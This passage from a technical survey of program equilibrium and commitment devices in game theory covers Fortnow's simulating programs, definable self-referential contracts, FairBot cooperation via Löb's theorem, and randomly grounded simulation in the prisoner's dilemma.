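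The table can reach (2.5, 7.5) in fight or relinquish by assigning (fight, relinquish) to 000 and 001, and (relinquish, fight) to the other six strings. If either player draws their string uniformly at random, all eight results are equally likely whatever the other player writes, so Player 1 wins one time in four.

The programs have to compare the agreed parts of their texts and read the strings separately. Tennenholtz's comparison of whole texts isn't enough, because two programs with different strings aren't identical, and a program that only checked for an exact copy would punish a player who had kept to the agreement.

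Cooper and colleagues suggest the same method for programs that need a long random sequence. A real program can't contain an infinite sequence, so each player would include a finite random seed in their program, and the programs would combine the seeds to generate the sequence. This creates a small weakness in Cooper and colleagues' own programs, which simulate one another to a random depth, because a finite seed implies a maximum depth. A program that detected it had reached the maximum could defect, since no other program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues expect long seeds to make this hard to exploit but leave the details to future work. They also define a version of the program game in which all programs receive the same random sequence, so that the players can correlate their actions without choosing their programs at random.

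### Punishing an action that the program already knows

Fortnow's programs use the strings only if both players have kept to the agreement. If the other player's text differs from the agreed one in anything but its string, the program does two things:

1. It runs the other program on the two texts that the players actually submitted.
2. If the other program outputs an action, it plays the reply that gives the other player the lowest payoff.

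In effect, the deviating player moves first. The copier's program determines which style the trend setter's program will use and matches it, whereas private play prevents a device from doing the same. The trend setter can therefore get at most 1 by deviating, even by choosing a program at random, although their minmax value is 2.

Harsher punishment makes more payoffs possible. For example, the players can agree on a lottery that gives the trend setter the 10 in 15% of cases, for expected payoffs of (1.5, 8.5). In a voluntary device space, the trend setter would opt out and get at least 2. With Fortnow's programs, a trend setter who deviated would get at most 1. Ten-bit strings let the players assign 154 of the 1,024 possible results to the trend setter, which yields about (1.504, 8.496) before any deduction for computing time. Longer strings come closer to (1.5, 8.5). The programs can reach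 or approach any payoffs in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 9) and (9, 1), while the triangle for voluntary devices has corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2).

The benefit of knowing the other player's action depends on the game. The table gives the highest payoff player 1 can get against a player 2 who tries to minimize it.

| Base game | Player 2 knows player 1's action | Neither knows the other's action | Player 1 knows player 2's action |
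|---|---|---|---|
| **prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **fight or relinquish** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **custody dispute** | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| **two fighting styles** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The left column is the pure maximin value, the most player 1 can guarantee with a fixed action. The middle column is the minmax value, and the right column is the pure minmax value. In the first two games, defecting or fighting is best whatever the other player does, so a player gains nothing by hiding the action. In the custody dispute, a player who knows whether the other will insist can always match that choice, which leaves both with 0.

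Fortnow says that his theorem covers payoffs down to each player's "pure minimax", but the formulas printed in the working paper don't match the proof. For player 1, he gives

min over *a*₂ of max over *a*₁ of *u*₂(*a*₁, *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the players' actions and *u*₂ is player 2's payoff. In the game with two fighting styles, this equals 0, because the copier gets 0 by relinquishing whatever the trend setter does. That can't be the right limit for the trend setter. If an agreement gave them only 0.5, they could submit a program that fought at once and get almost 1 even in the worst case.

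Replacing *u*₂ with *u*₁ gives the pure minmax value of 3. This would exclude (2, 8), which devices already support, although Fortnow presents his theorem as stronger than earlier ones. The proof actually limits a deviating player 1 to

max over *a*₁ of min over *a*₂ of *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂),

which is the pure maximin value of 1. The formula for player 2 has the same error with the roles reversed.

Bastianello and Ismail's two-player theorem has the same lower limit on payoffs but doesn't use programs. Both players using style A is therefore an equilibrium outcome in their model, even though the trend setter gets 1.

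The harsher punishment works only because simulation reveals the result of the deviating player's random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who can profit by cooperating. Bob then has to keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can simulate Bob's actual choice, she can predict even a random password and steal the money, so Bob refuses to cooperate. If she can learn only how likely he is to choose each password, a random one protects him and they can cooperate.

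Fortnow's deterministic programs leave a deviating player as exposed as Bob is in the first case. If the trend setter could submit a program that tossed a coin after the copier's program had finished, simulation would reveal only that the two styles were equally likely. The trend setter would then get at least 2 on average, whichever style the copier chose. The same is true in every finite two-player game because, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most a player can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals their minmax value.

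### What private play prevents

If we ignore the penalty for computation, we can treat Fortnow's programs as devices and check whether any are neutral. A program that always uses style A satisfies unconditioned play. But the copier's program responds to it with style A, and would respond with style B to a program that always uses style B, which violates private play. Disguising the program's text doesn't help, because the copier's program can run it and see what it does.

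Now suppose the trend setter may also submit nothing and choose a style in private. The copier's program can respond to the trend setter opting out, but it has no program to run, so it can't discover the style. The trend setter can then get at least their minmax value of 2, so the lottery with payoffs of (1.5, 8.5) is no longer an equilibrium.

All of Fortnow's programs are still available, and they can still examine and run any program that a player submits. Private play protects only a player who doesn't submit a program, but that is enough to keep every equilibrium payoff at or above the minmax value. Without private play, the lower limit on equilibrium payoffs may fall as far as the pure maximin value.

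This can matter a great deal, as in Fortnow's largest-integer game. Two players each name an integer. The player with the larger one gets 100 and the other gets nothing, or each gets 50 if they tie. The game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, because whatever distribution one player uses, the other can name an integer large enough to win almost every time. Each player would therefore need to get nearly 100 in equilibrium, but their payoffs always total 100.

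Fortnow has each player submit a program that outputs 1 if the other player's program text is as agreed. Otherwise, it runs the other program and adds 1 to its output. If both players submit the agreed program, they tie and get almost 50 each. A player who deviates gets 0, because their program either outputs a smaller integer than the other player's or never outputs one.

He observes that the earlier models have no equilibrium in this game. Voluntary device spaces have none because a player can always opt out and get nearly 100 by privately naming a large enough integer. Kalai and colleagues say in a footnote that their results extend easily to games with infinitely many actions, but the extended theorem would hold only vacuously here, because no feasible payoff is individually rational.

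### Paying for computation

In Fortnow's model, a player whose program takes *t* steps receives the base-game payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology. With that δ, a billion steps reduce a player's payoff by 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63%.

A player whose program never halts gets 0. If only one program halts, its player gets the highest payoff possible with the action the program chose, reduced for the program's running time. These rules give every pair of programs a definite payoff without restricting the programming language. They also remove the incentive to block punishment by never halting. If a deviating player's program tries to simulate the program that is simulating it, neither halts and both players get 0.

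In a device game, the payoffs depend only on the actions. Here, two programs that choose the same action may earn their players different amounts, so strictly speaking this isn't a device game.

When both players keep to the agreement, their programs only compare the texts, combine the strings and look up an action, without running each other. This takes the same number of steps for every string, so a player can't save time by favouring a particular string.

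These steps still reduce the payoffs slightly, which is one reason Fortnow can only approximate his targets. The other is that there are more possible lotteries than programs, since the programs are countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and the lotteries are not. With *n*-bit strings, for example, every probability must be a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ. His Theorem 3 therefore states that for any margin of error, the players can get within that margin of the target if δ is close enough to 1. Although the payoffs are approximate, the programs form an exact Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by deviating.

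The theorem also requires that each player be able to get more than the limit in at least one outcome of the base game. Fortnow gives an example that violates this condition.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the target is (1, 3), which the players can reach by playing (U, L) half the time and (D, R) the other half. Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing U and can never get more. If player 1's program spends time checking player 2's text, player 1 gets slightly less than 1, so player 1 does better by submitting a program that plays U immediately.

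Player 1's program therefore has to act at once in any equilibrium near the target, without examining player 2's program. It must also play U at least some of the time, because player 2 gets only 1 when player 1 plays D. Player 2 then does better with L than with R, since L gives 5 instead of 4 against U and the same payoff against D. Once player 2 always plays L, player 1 always plays U, and the payoffs are close to (1, 5), so no equilibrium comes close to (1, 3).

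Commitment devices can support (1, 3) exactly. Both players propose the lottery, and player 1's fallback of D limits player 2's payoff to 1 if player 2 deviates. Player 1 can't gain by deviating, because no outcome gives them more than 1. Unlike programs, devices can respond to each other without reducing the payoffs.

Discounting payoffs for computation time can also change how players approach the base game. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. In the earlier models, the only equilibrium is perfect play. At his suggested value of δ, a player who searched every line of play would get less than by resigning immediately. He argues, without proving it, that players would instead look a few moves ahead and evaluate the resulting positions, much as people and chess programs do.

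### What must stay hidden

The three models require secrecy at different stages. In Kalai and colleagues' proof, the random numbers must stay secret only until both players have submitted their devices. Fallbacks and uncommitted players' actions must stay hidden from the other player's device even after that.

In Tennenholtz's program games, a program can openly list the probabilities it will use for the agreed outcome and for punishment. Only the actual draws have to stay hidden, and they do, because no one carries out the mixed strategies until all the programs have finished.

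In Fortnow's model, the strings must stay secret until both players have submitted their programs, after which the programs can read everything. If player 1 knew that player 2 had written 100 in the three-bit example, player 1 could also write 100, produce 000 and win.

Kalai and colleagues propose replacing sealed envelopes with a factoring method, which hides a random choice in the number of prime factors of a large integer. Players could then publish their submissions openly. Even if one player submits first, the other learns nothing that would help them win the lottery.

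The same method could protect a player who prefers not to commit. The trend setter could publish an integer and announce that two prime factors mean style A and three mean style B, then reveal the factors only after the copier's program had finished. The program could read the announcement but couldn't tell which style to use. In Fortnow's model, trying to factor the integer would also reduce the copier's payoff, because the payoff shrinks as the program runs longer. At his suggested value of δ, a program that ran for 10¹⁴ steps would leave its player less than one part in 10⁴³ of the payoff. The players would still need a rule for what happens if the trend setter refuses to reveal the factors.

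Zhu and colleagues object that players must reveal their commitments, and they think this may also lead to incompatible implementations. The objection applies to some models more than others. With the devices in Kalai and colleagues' proof, for example, the fallback can stay sealed until a player has to carry it out.

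## Who decides which devices exist?

Fortnow's programs can hold the trend setter to a payoff of 1, while a voluntary device space always lets the trend setter get at least 2. The two cases have the same base game and differ only in the available commitments. No device space can offer every commitment the players might want, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

### Why some responses are always missing

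If each player has at least two actions, the players can't both have a device for every response rule, because each would then have more devices than the other. We can construct a missing rule using Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose player 1 has no more devices than player 2. We can then pair each of player 1's devices with a different one of player 2's, and define a response rule for player 1 that, against each of player 2's paired devices, plays a different action from the one that device's partner plays against it. This rule differs from each of player 1's devices in at least one case, so none of them follows it. If player 2 has fewer devices, the same argument gives a rule that none of player 2's devices follows.

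One player can have every possible response, as at the third level of Howard's hierarchy, but only if the other has fewer devices. In the divorce example, a spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one or appear in person. Under private play, a device can cooperate or defect against each of these, which gives eight possible response rules. The devices in the example cover only three, and the missing rules include defecting against tough lawyers and cooperating with everyone else. If both spouses could also hire lawyers who followed the five missing rules, each spouse could hire any of seven kinds of lawyer or appear in person, and there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

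### Would smoother responses help?

Cantor's argument depends on changing each device's action to a different one. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant considers agents that choose probabilities instead. Each agent observes another agent and then takes one of two actions. Its policy gives the probability of taking the first action for every agent it might observe. Policies must be continuous, so a small change in the observed agent can change the probability only slightly. He asks whether some space of agents contains an agent for every continuous policy, with each agent's policy also varying continuously with the agent.

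The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out. To construct a missing policy, we would need a continuous function that changes every probability to a different one. No such function exists, because every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself leaves at least one number unchanged, which is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For example, replacing *p* with 1 − *p* leaves ½ unchanged. If agents have to choose one of the two actions outright, however, swapping the actions changes every choice, and the argument works again. The devices of Kalai and colleagues choose actions outright, so continuity wouldn't remove the limit if both players chose devices from the same space.

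Continuity also excludes some useful responses. A commenter on Garrabrant's post points out that continuous agents can't play matching pennies perfectly, because the best reply jumps when the other player's probability passes ½. The copier faces the same jump when choosing between the two fighting styles. If lotteries with similar odds count as close, continuity also excludes the devices used to prove the commitment folk theorem, which abandon the lottery if the proposals differ at all.

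The problem may have a negative answer. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims to prove from the standard axioms of set theory that no such space exists. The proof is short, and for one step near the end McCallum writes only that there "should be no difficulty". *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes McCallum's work without reproducing the proofs, so the claim still needs independent confirmation. McCallum also claims a positive result for a looser version of the problem that uses two different notions of closeness for the same set of agents.

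Which devices can exist can depend on the rules of logic. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, construct a mathematical universe in which one numbered list contains every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. If we number the devices and let each one choose a probability, a response rule is such a sequence, so in this universe one list of devices could include every rule. But the universe lacks the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) and a weak form of the axiom of choice. Cantor's argument also still rules out a complete list there if devices must choose between two actions outright.

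### Choosing the devices chooses the outcomes

Kalai and colleagues consider two possible sources of devices. An outside body might construct them, which would make the subject part of implementation theory, the study of how to design rules whose equilibria have the desired outcomes. Or the players might develop devices themselves, which raises questions about how they acquire a vocabulary for expressing commitments.

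Their example of a natural source of devices is a real estate office. The agent keeps a stock of contracts, and the buyer and the seller each choose one to sign. The sale takes place only if both sign the same contract. The agent decides which agreements are possible, although neither party has to sign.

A designer may not want a complete device space. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to support only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In fight or relinquish, the device space with two labels comes close to this, since its only equilibrium payoffs are (5, 5) and (2, 2). The five-label version is just as voluntary, but it favours player 2 because it supports (2, 8) and not (5, 5).

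### The objection to hand-picked contracts

Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, object to choosing the available contracts with a particular outcome in mind. They start from a tax rule in Pennsylvania, which exempts people who work there but live in a state with a "reciprocal" agreement. Suppose two states would both gain from exempting each other's residents. If one state does so unconditionally, the other has no reason to do the same. Each state therefore needs a reciprocal contract, which exempts the other state's residents if that state also offers a reciprocal contract, and taxes them otherwise. This definition is circular because it uses the term it defines.

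A modeller could treat "reciprocal contract" as just a name. The available contracts would be those that set a fixed tax rate, plus one called *r*. The modeller would declare that both states grant the exemption if both choose *r*. Mutual exemption is then an equilibrium.

Peters and Szentes think this achieves little, because the modeller has restricted the contracts to get the desired result. The list leaves out other contracts that make sense, such as one that exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on forever. The list also has to grow whenever the situation becomes more complicated. For example, if one state should grant a full exemption and the other a partial one, the modeller needs two special contracts that refer to each other.

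The flexible lawyer resembles *r*, since the divorce example stipulates that two flexible lawyers cooperate. Peters and Szentes don't direct this objection at Kalai and colleagues, who weren't replying to it when they explained their model's purpose. Kalai and colleagues wanted to map the mathematical possibilities, and acknowledge that their devices may not be natural in real life. They leave it to later research, which might draw on psychology, to determine which devices are natural.

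One suitable device space is enough for that purpose. The one in Kalai and colleagues' proof is also less tailored than *r*, because it supports every individually rational payoff and doesn't depend on the payoffs in the base game. It leaves out devices that could react to a planned punishment, but they say that other proofs could use more natural device spaces.

A hand-picked set of devices is enough to show that an outcome is possible, but showing that an outcome is impossible requires a set that includes everything the players might reasonably write. Peters and Szentes need such a set because they study what contracts can't achieve when players have private information. They find outcomes that a central mechanism designer could bring about but no equilibrium in contracts can.

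### A contract that refers to itself

Peters and Szentes choose a language rather than list the contracts. The language can express statements about whole numbers, and players may submit any finite text in it that defines a response to the other player's contract. Each text has its own number, called its Gödel code, so a contract can depend on the other player's contract through that contract's code.

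In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract is therefore a function that assigns C or D to every whole number. The function is definable if a formula in the language specifies the action for each number. For example, if 0 stands for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the formula "*y* is 0 or 1, and *n* + *y* is even" defines a contract that cooperates when the other contract's code *n* is even and defects when it is odd. If the players submit contracts *c*₁ and *c*₂, with codes [*c*₁] and [*c*₂], player 1 plays *c*₁([*c*₂]) and player 2 plays *c*₂([*c*₁]), so every pair of contracts has exactly one outcome.

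The reciprocal contract should cooperate only with its own code. A player can't just write the code into the contract, because the code depends on the whole text, including any number written in it. Peters and Szentes solve this by writing a contract with blanks and filling them in with its own code:

1. The player writes an unfinished text: "Cooperate if the other contract is text number ___ with its blanks filled in with ___. Otherwise, defect."
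2. The player works out the code of this unfinished text. Suppose it is 17, although real Gödel codes are far larger.
3. The player fills in both blanks with 17: "Cooperate if the other contract is text number 17 with its blanks filled in with 17. Otherwise, defect."

Text number 17 is the unfinished text from the first step. Filling in its blanks with 17 gives the finished contract from the third step, so the finished contract cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If its code is 4,203, the contract contains the number 17 and a way to calculate 4,203 from it, but not 4,203 itself. The quining program, which uses one phrase twice, relies on the same trick.

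In symbols, let ⟨*x*⟩ be the text with code *x*, and let ⟨*x*⟩(*x*) be that text with its blanks filled in with *x*. The unfinished contract is

*c*ₓ(*n*) = C if *n* = [⟨*x*⟩(*x*)], and D otherwise.

If *k* is the code of this unfinished text, then ⟨*k*⟩(*k*) is the finished contract *c*ₖ. Setting *x* = *k* therefore gives

*c*ₖ(*n*) = C if *n* = [*c*ₖ], and D otherwise.

Two copies of a reciprocal contract form an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, for the same reason that two exact-copy programs do. Any language that can express enough arithmetic already contains such a contract, so nobody has to add one.

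### What definable contracts achieve

In the general model of Peters and Szentes, a contract may allow its player several actions. The players submit their contracts simultaneously, the contracts determine which actions each player may still take, and the players then choose among them. Their Theorem 1 covers any finite number of players who know one another's payoffs:

A combination of actions is the outcome of a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least their pure minmax value.

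"Subgame-perfect" means the players also choose optimally in the second stage, whichever contracts they submitted. The pure minmax value assumes that the others punish with fixed actions. A player can't get less than this value in equilibrium, because the player could submit a contract that allows every action and then reply optimally to the others.

To support an outcome that meets this condition, each player's contract checks the codes of all the other contracts. If exactly one code is wrong, the contract punishes the player who submitted it. Otherwise, it plays the agreed action, even if two or more codes are wrong. The players' contracts may differ, so each unfinished text has blanks for the codes of all the players' unfinished texts.

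In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In fight or relinquish, it allows only mutual fighting. In the game with two fighting styles, it allows no outcome, like Rubinstein's condition for program games.

Peters and Szentes also let players draw their contracts at random, adapting the construction of Kalai and colleagues. They note that the devices in the commitment folk theorem's equilibria are definable if all the probabilities are rational. Their Theorem 2 then supports correlated strategies with rational probabilities, subject to a lower limit on payoffs that allows for mixed punishments. So a language designed without any particular game in mind can express these artificial-looking devices, except those that need irrational probabilities.

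The second stage offers another way to hide a punishment. If the trend setter deviates, the copier's contract can allow both fighting styles, and the copier can toss a coin to choose one. The toss happens after the contracts take effect, so no contract can react to it. The trend setter then gets at most 2 on average, as in the device space that leaves out the reacting devices.

### Contracts that no computer could carry out

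A computer could carry out the contracts that Peters and Szentes use to support individually rational outcomes, but some other definable contracts are impossible for any computer to carry out. One example is a contract that cooperates only if the other player's text is a program that eventually halts. A formula can express this condition as "the program stops after some number of steps", but Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program halts.

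One of the two reasons Peters and Szentes give for allowing such contracts is that doing so avoids programs that run forever. They consider it arbitrary to admit only programs that halt, so they enlarge the set of contracts instead. Every definable contract has a response to every code, whether or not anyone can calculate it. The payoffs are therefore well defined, but a judge could face a contract whose required action no general method can determine.

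The other reason is that a computable contract can't always tell whether two differently written contracts do the same thing. A definable contract can, for example, cooperate with every program that computes the same function as a given one, which would avoid the fragility of exact matching.

Peters and Szentes go further and say that a definable contract can recognize every definable contract that describes the same function as a given contract *c*\*, but this can't be right in general. If some formula could test for this, we could take any statement about whole numbers and write a contract that acts like *c*\* if the statement is true and differently if it is false. This contract would describe the same function as *c*\* exactly when the statement was true, so the formula could distinguish every true statement from every false one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language can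 do this. The test is possible if it only has to work for a narrower class, such as computable contracts.

Cantor's argument gives a simpler example of a rule the language can't express: "Do the opposite of what the other contract does against a copy of itself." A contract that followed this rule would have to do the opposite of what it does when it meets its own copy. Definable contracts therefore also leave out some responses, but because of the choice of language, not a modeller's choice of outcome.

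### Responding to actions after all

Bastianello and Ismail avoid selecting devices by letting players use every rule that responds to the other player's action. The base game completely determines this set of rules. In the game with two fighting styles, for example, each player has 3³ = 27 rules. Cantor's limit doesn't apply because the rules respond to actions, not to each other. But some pairs of rules have no consistent outcome and others have several, so the modeller still has to choose what happens in those cases.

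In the basic version of the model, the players have an agreement if one consistent outcome is at least as good for both of them as every other. Without an agreement, both get the worst payoff in the game, which is 0 in the examples here.

Under the two-player folk theorem, the equilibrium outcomes are the action pairs that give each player at least their pure maximin value. Each player supports such a pair by playing their part if the other does, and otherwise choosing the reply that hurts the other most.

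For example, suppose the target is for both players to use style A, which gives the trend setter 1 and the copier 3. The copier's rule is to match whichever style the trend setter uses. If the trend setter always uses style B, the copier does too, and the trend setter still gets 1. If the trend setter's rule is instead to use whichever style the copier doesn't, no outcome is consistent with both rules, and both players get 0.

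This equilibrium depends on the penalty for disagreement. Bastianello and Ismail also consider a different penalty: when the rules have no consistent outcome, each player gets their average payoff over all the action pairs that satisfy at least one player's rule. Suppose the trend setter uses the opposite style to the copier's and fights in style A if the copier relinquishes. The copier still matches the trend setter's style and uses style A if the trend setter relinquishes. The trend setter's payoffs are then as follows.

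| Whose rule the action pair satisfies | Action pairs, trend setter first | Trend setter's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **trend setter's** | (B, A), (A, B), (A, relinquish) | 3, 3, 10 |
| **copier's** | (A, A), (B, B), (relinquish, A) | 1, 1, 0 |

The average is 18/6 = 3, so the trend setter gains by disagreeing, and the original pair of rules is no longer an equilibrium. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is still an equilibrium after the same change, because a player who mismatches against a matcher gets the average of all four cells, which is 2, while agreeing to cooperate gives 3.

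Bastianello and Ismail prove that, under the original penalty, every three-player game has an equilibrium whose outcome is efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for some players and worse for none. With four or more players, the penalty makes every outcome an equilibrium, so they turn to strong equilibria, which also withstand deviations by groups. They show that a strong equilibrium exists whenever some outcome gives two players their highest payoffs in the game. Those two have no reason to join a deviation, and their rules can prevent the other players from reaching a new agreement without them.

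Peters and Szentes reject contracts that respond to actions, because an outside mediator would have to choose an outcome whenever the contracts were ambiguous or contradictory. They think this defeats the purpose of letting the players' own contracts determine the outcome. Bastianello and Ismail suggest that players could do without a third party if they had a common understanding of how to settle disagreements, for example by tossing a coin. But the worst-payoff rule is harder to apply without a third party. In the game with two fighting styles, both players get 0 only if both relinquish, and each would rather fight, so someone would have to make them relinquish.

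## Can devices cooperate with more than exact copies?

Both folk theorems rely on comparing what the players submit. Tennenholtz's programs compare texts, and the devices of Kalai and colleagues compare proposals. Any mismatch leads to punishment, even one that would never affect how anyone plays.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge report in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (2013) that J. V. Howard noticed a few added spaces would stop his self-recognizing program from recognizing an otherwise identical copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the devices in the folk theorems share this weakness.

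Suppose a second law firm opens in the divorce example. Its flexible lawyers, like the first firm's, cooperate with flexible lawyers from their own firm and defect against everyone else.

| | flexible, firm 1 | flexible, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **flexible, firm 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **flexible, firm 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Spouses who both hire from the same firm are in equilibrium and get 3 each. Spouses who hire from different firms get 1 each, although both wanted a cooperative lawyer. If a new lawyer copied firm 1's behaviour exactly and so cooperated with firm 1's flexible lawyers, the new lawyer's client would get 0, because firm 1's lawyer would not recognize the newcomer and would defect.

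The designer of the device space can fix this by making the two firms' flexible lawyers cooperate with each other. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, because a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer or appears in person still faces defection. LaVictoire and colleagues consider the same fix for programs, which would cooperate with any partner on a list. But whoever writes the list would have to foresee every partner and check that each one cooperates in return, so they look instead for a program that can determine without a list which partners to cooperate with.

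### Conditions on behaviour

No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, which limits comparing programs by what they do instead of how they are written. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore use a much simpler language, in which a program is a decision tree whose branches depend on what the players do. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each program reduces to a condition for cooperating. An outcome is coherent if each player's action agrees with that player's condition. The wording of a condition doesn't matter, so "cooperate if the other player does" has the same effect as "cooperate unless the other player defects".

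This approach brings back the trouble with matching and mismatching, because some pairs of programs have several coherent outcomes and others have none. The language also lets a program condition on its own player's action. If a program cooperates exactly when its own player defects, it has no coherent outcome against any program. If two programs each cooperate exactly when their own player cooperates, all four outcomes are coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no fast method for doing so.

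They don't consider missing or multiple outcomes a flaw in their definition, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. But such a game still has a payoff for every pair of strategies, while under their definition some pairs of programs have no definite payoff. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the approach therefore doesn't correspond to an algorithm. To turn it into a device space, someone would have to pick one outcome for each pair, as Bastianello and Ismail do for their rules.

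### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

LaVictoire and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which reads the opponent's text and looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and it can also express statements about programs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its player never gets 0.

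Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it may seem that both proof searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. None of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

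The argument uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P*", then it also proves *P*. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of the programs, the second FairBot cooperates if *A* has a proof, and the first cooperates if *B* has a proof.
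2. Suppose the combined statement "*A* and *B*" has a proof. Then *A* has a proof, and so does *B*.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves that if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then *A* and *B*.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*". Both programs' searches succeed, and both cooperate.

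The argument needs only one statement when the two programs are identical, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this shorter version. The version with two statements also works when the programs' texts differ. LaVictoire and colleagues note that the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, even use different axioms.

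The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as Peters and Szentes's reciprocal contract. We construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* has a proof, then *P*". Suppose *S* has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so the statement "*S* has a proof" is also provable. Combining it with *S* gives a proof of *P*, so *P* holds by the theorem's assumption. We have shown that if *S* has a proof, then *P*. This is what *S* means, so we have proved *S*, and *P* follows.

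The argument doesn't work equally well for mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* examines the mirror image of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, provided the axioms treat the two words alike. Swapping them in two programs therefore also swaps the outcome. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, so two of the mirror-image programs defect against each other.

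If FairBot meets its mirror image, the swap turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates. FairBot's player gets 4, and the other player gets 0. The paper settles this previously open problem for a particular proof system, and the result was also checked with Lean, a computer program that verifies proofs. The mirror image also fails to cooperate with its own copy, even though it may sound more trusting than FairBot.

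### Proofs of limited length

No computer can run FairBot as described, because no program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. Critch considers a version that searches only for proofs of at most *k* characters. This search always ends, but it is no longer clear that Löb's theorem applies, because a proof that another proof exists also takes up characters, and the total might exceed the limit.

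Critch proves a version of the theorem that accounts for the length of proofs. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement that depends on *k*. Suppose we can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, then *p*(*k*) is provable for every *k* above some threshold. For an efficient proof system, Critch estimates that *f* only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits in *k*.

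To apply this to FairBot, we let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate, and set *f*(*k*) = *k*. FairBot satisfies the condition by definition, so the two FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small for any relevant proof, both defect.

A second theorem covers programs with different texts. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a proof of the opponent's cooperation within a length limit, and this limit must be higher for opponents with longer texts. Any two such programs cooperate if both have large enough limits. Adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code at most makes the necessary proof longer, whereas it would make two programs that cooperate only with exact copies defect.

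FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives its player 3 when defecting would give 4. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this loss with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against an unconditional cooperator. The flexible lawyer treats a spouse who appears in person the same way.

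The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the axiom has to be added.

Proofs are of little use if the opponent's program is too hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give a large neural network as an example, and consider programs that run the opponent's program instead of proving things about it.

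### Running the opponent, with a random stop

If two programs in the prisoner's dilemma each ran the other and copied its action, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that action.

If both players submit this program, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of stopping the chain, so the chance of at least *n* nested runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, the chain averages nine nested runs, and fewer than one in a hundred reaches 44. The last program cooperates and all the others copy that action, so both players cooperate.

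Now suppose player 2 keeps this program while player 1 submits one that defects against it with probability *d*. Player 2's program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs player 1's program and copies the result, so overall it defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting gains player 1 one unit whatever player 2 does, and player 2's defection costs player 1 three units whatever player 1 does. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

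3 + *d* − 3(1 − ε)*d* = 3 − (2 − 3ε)*d*.

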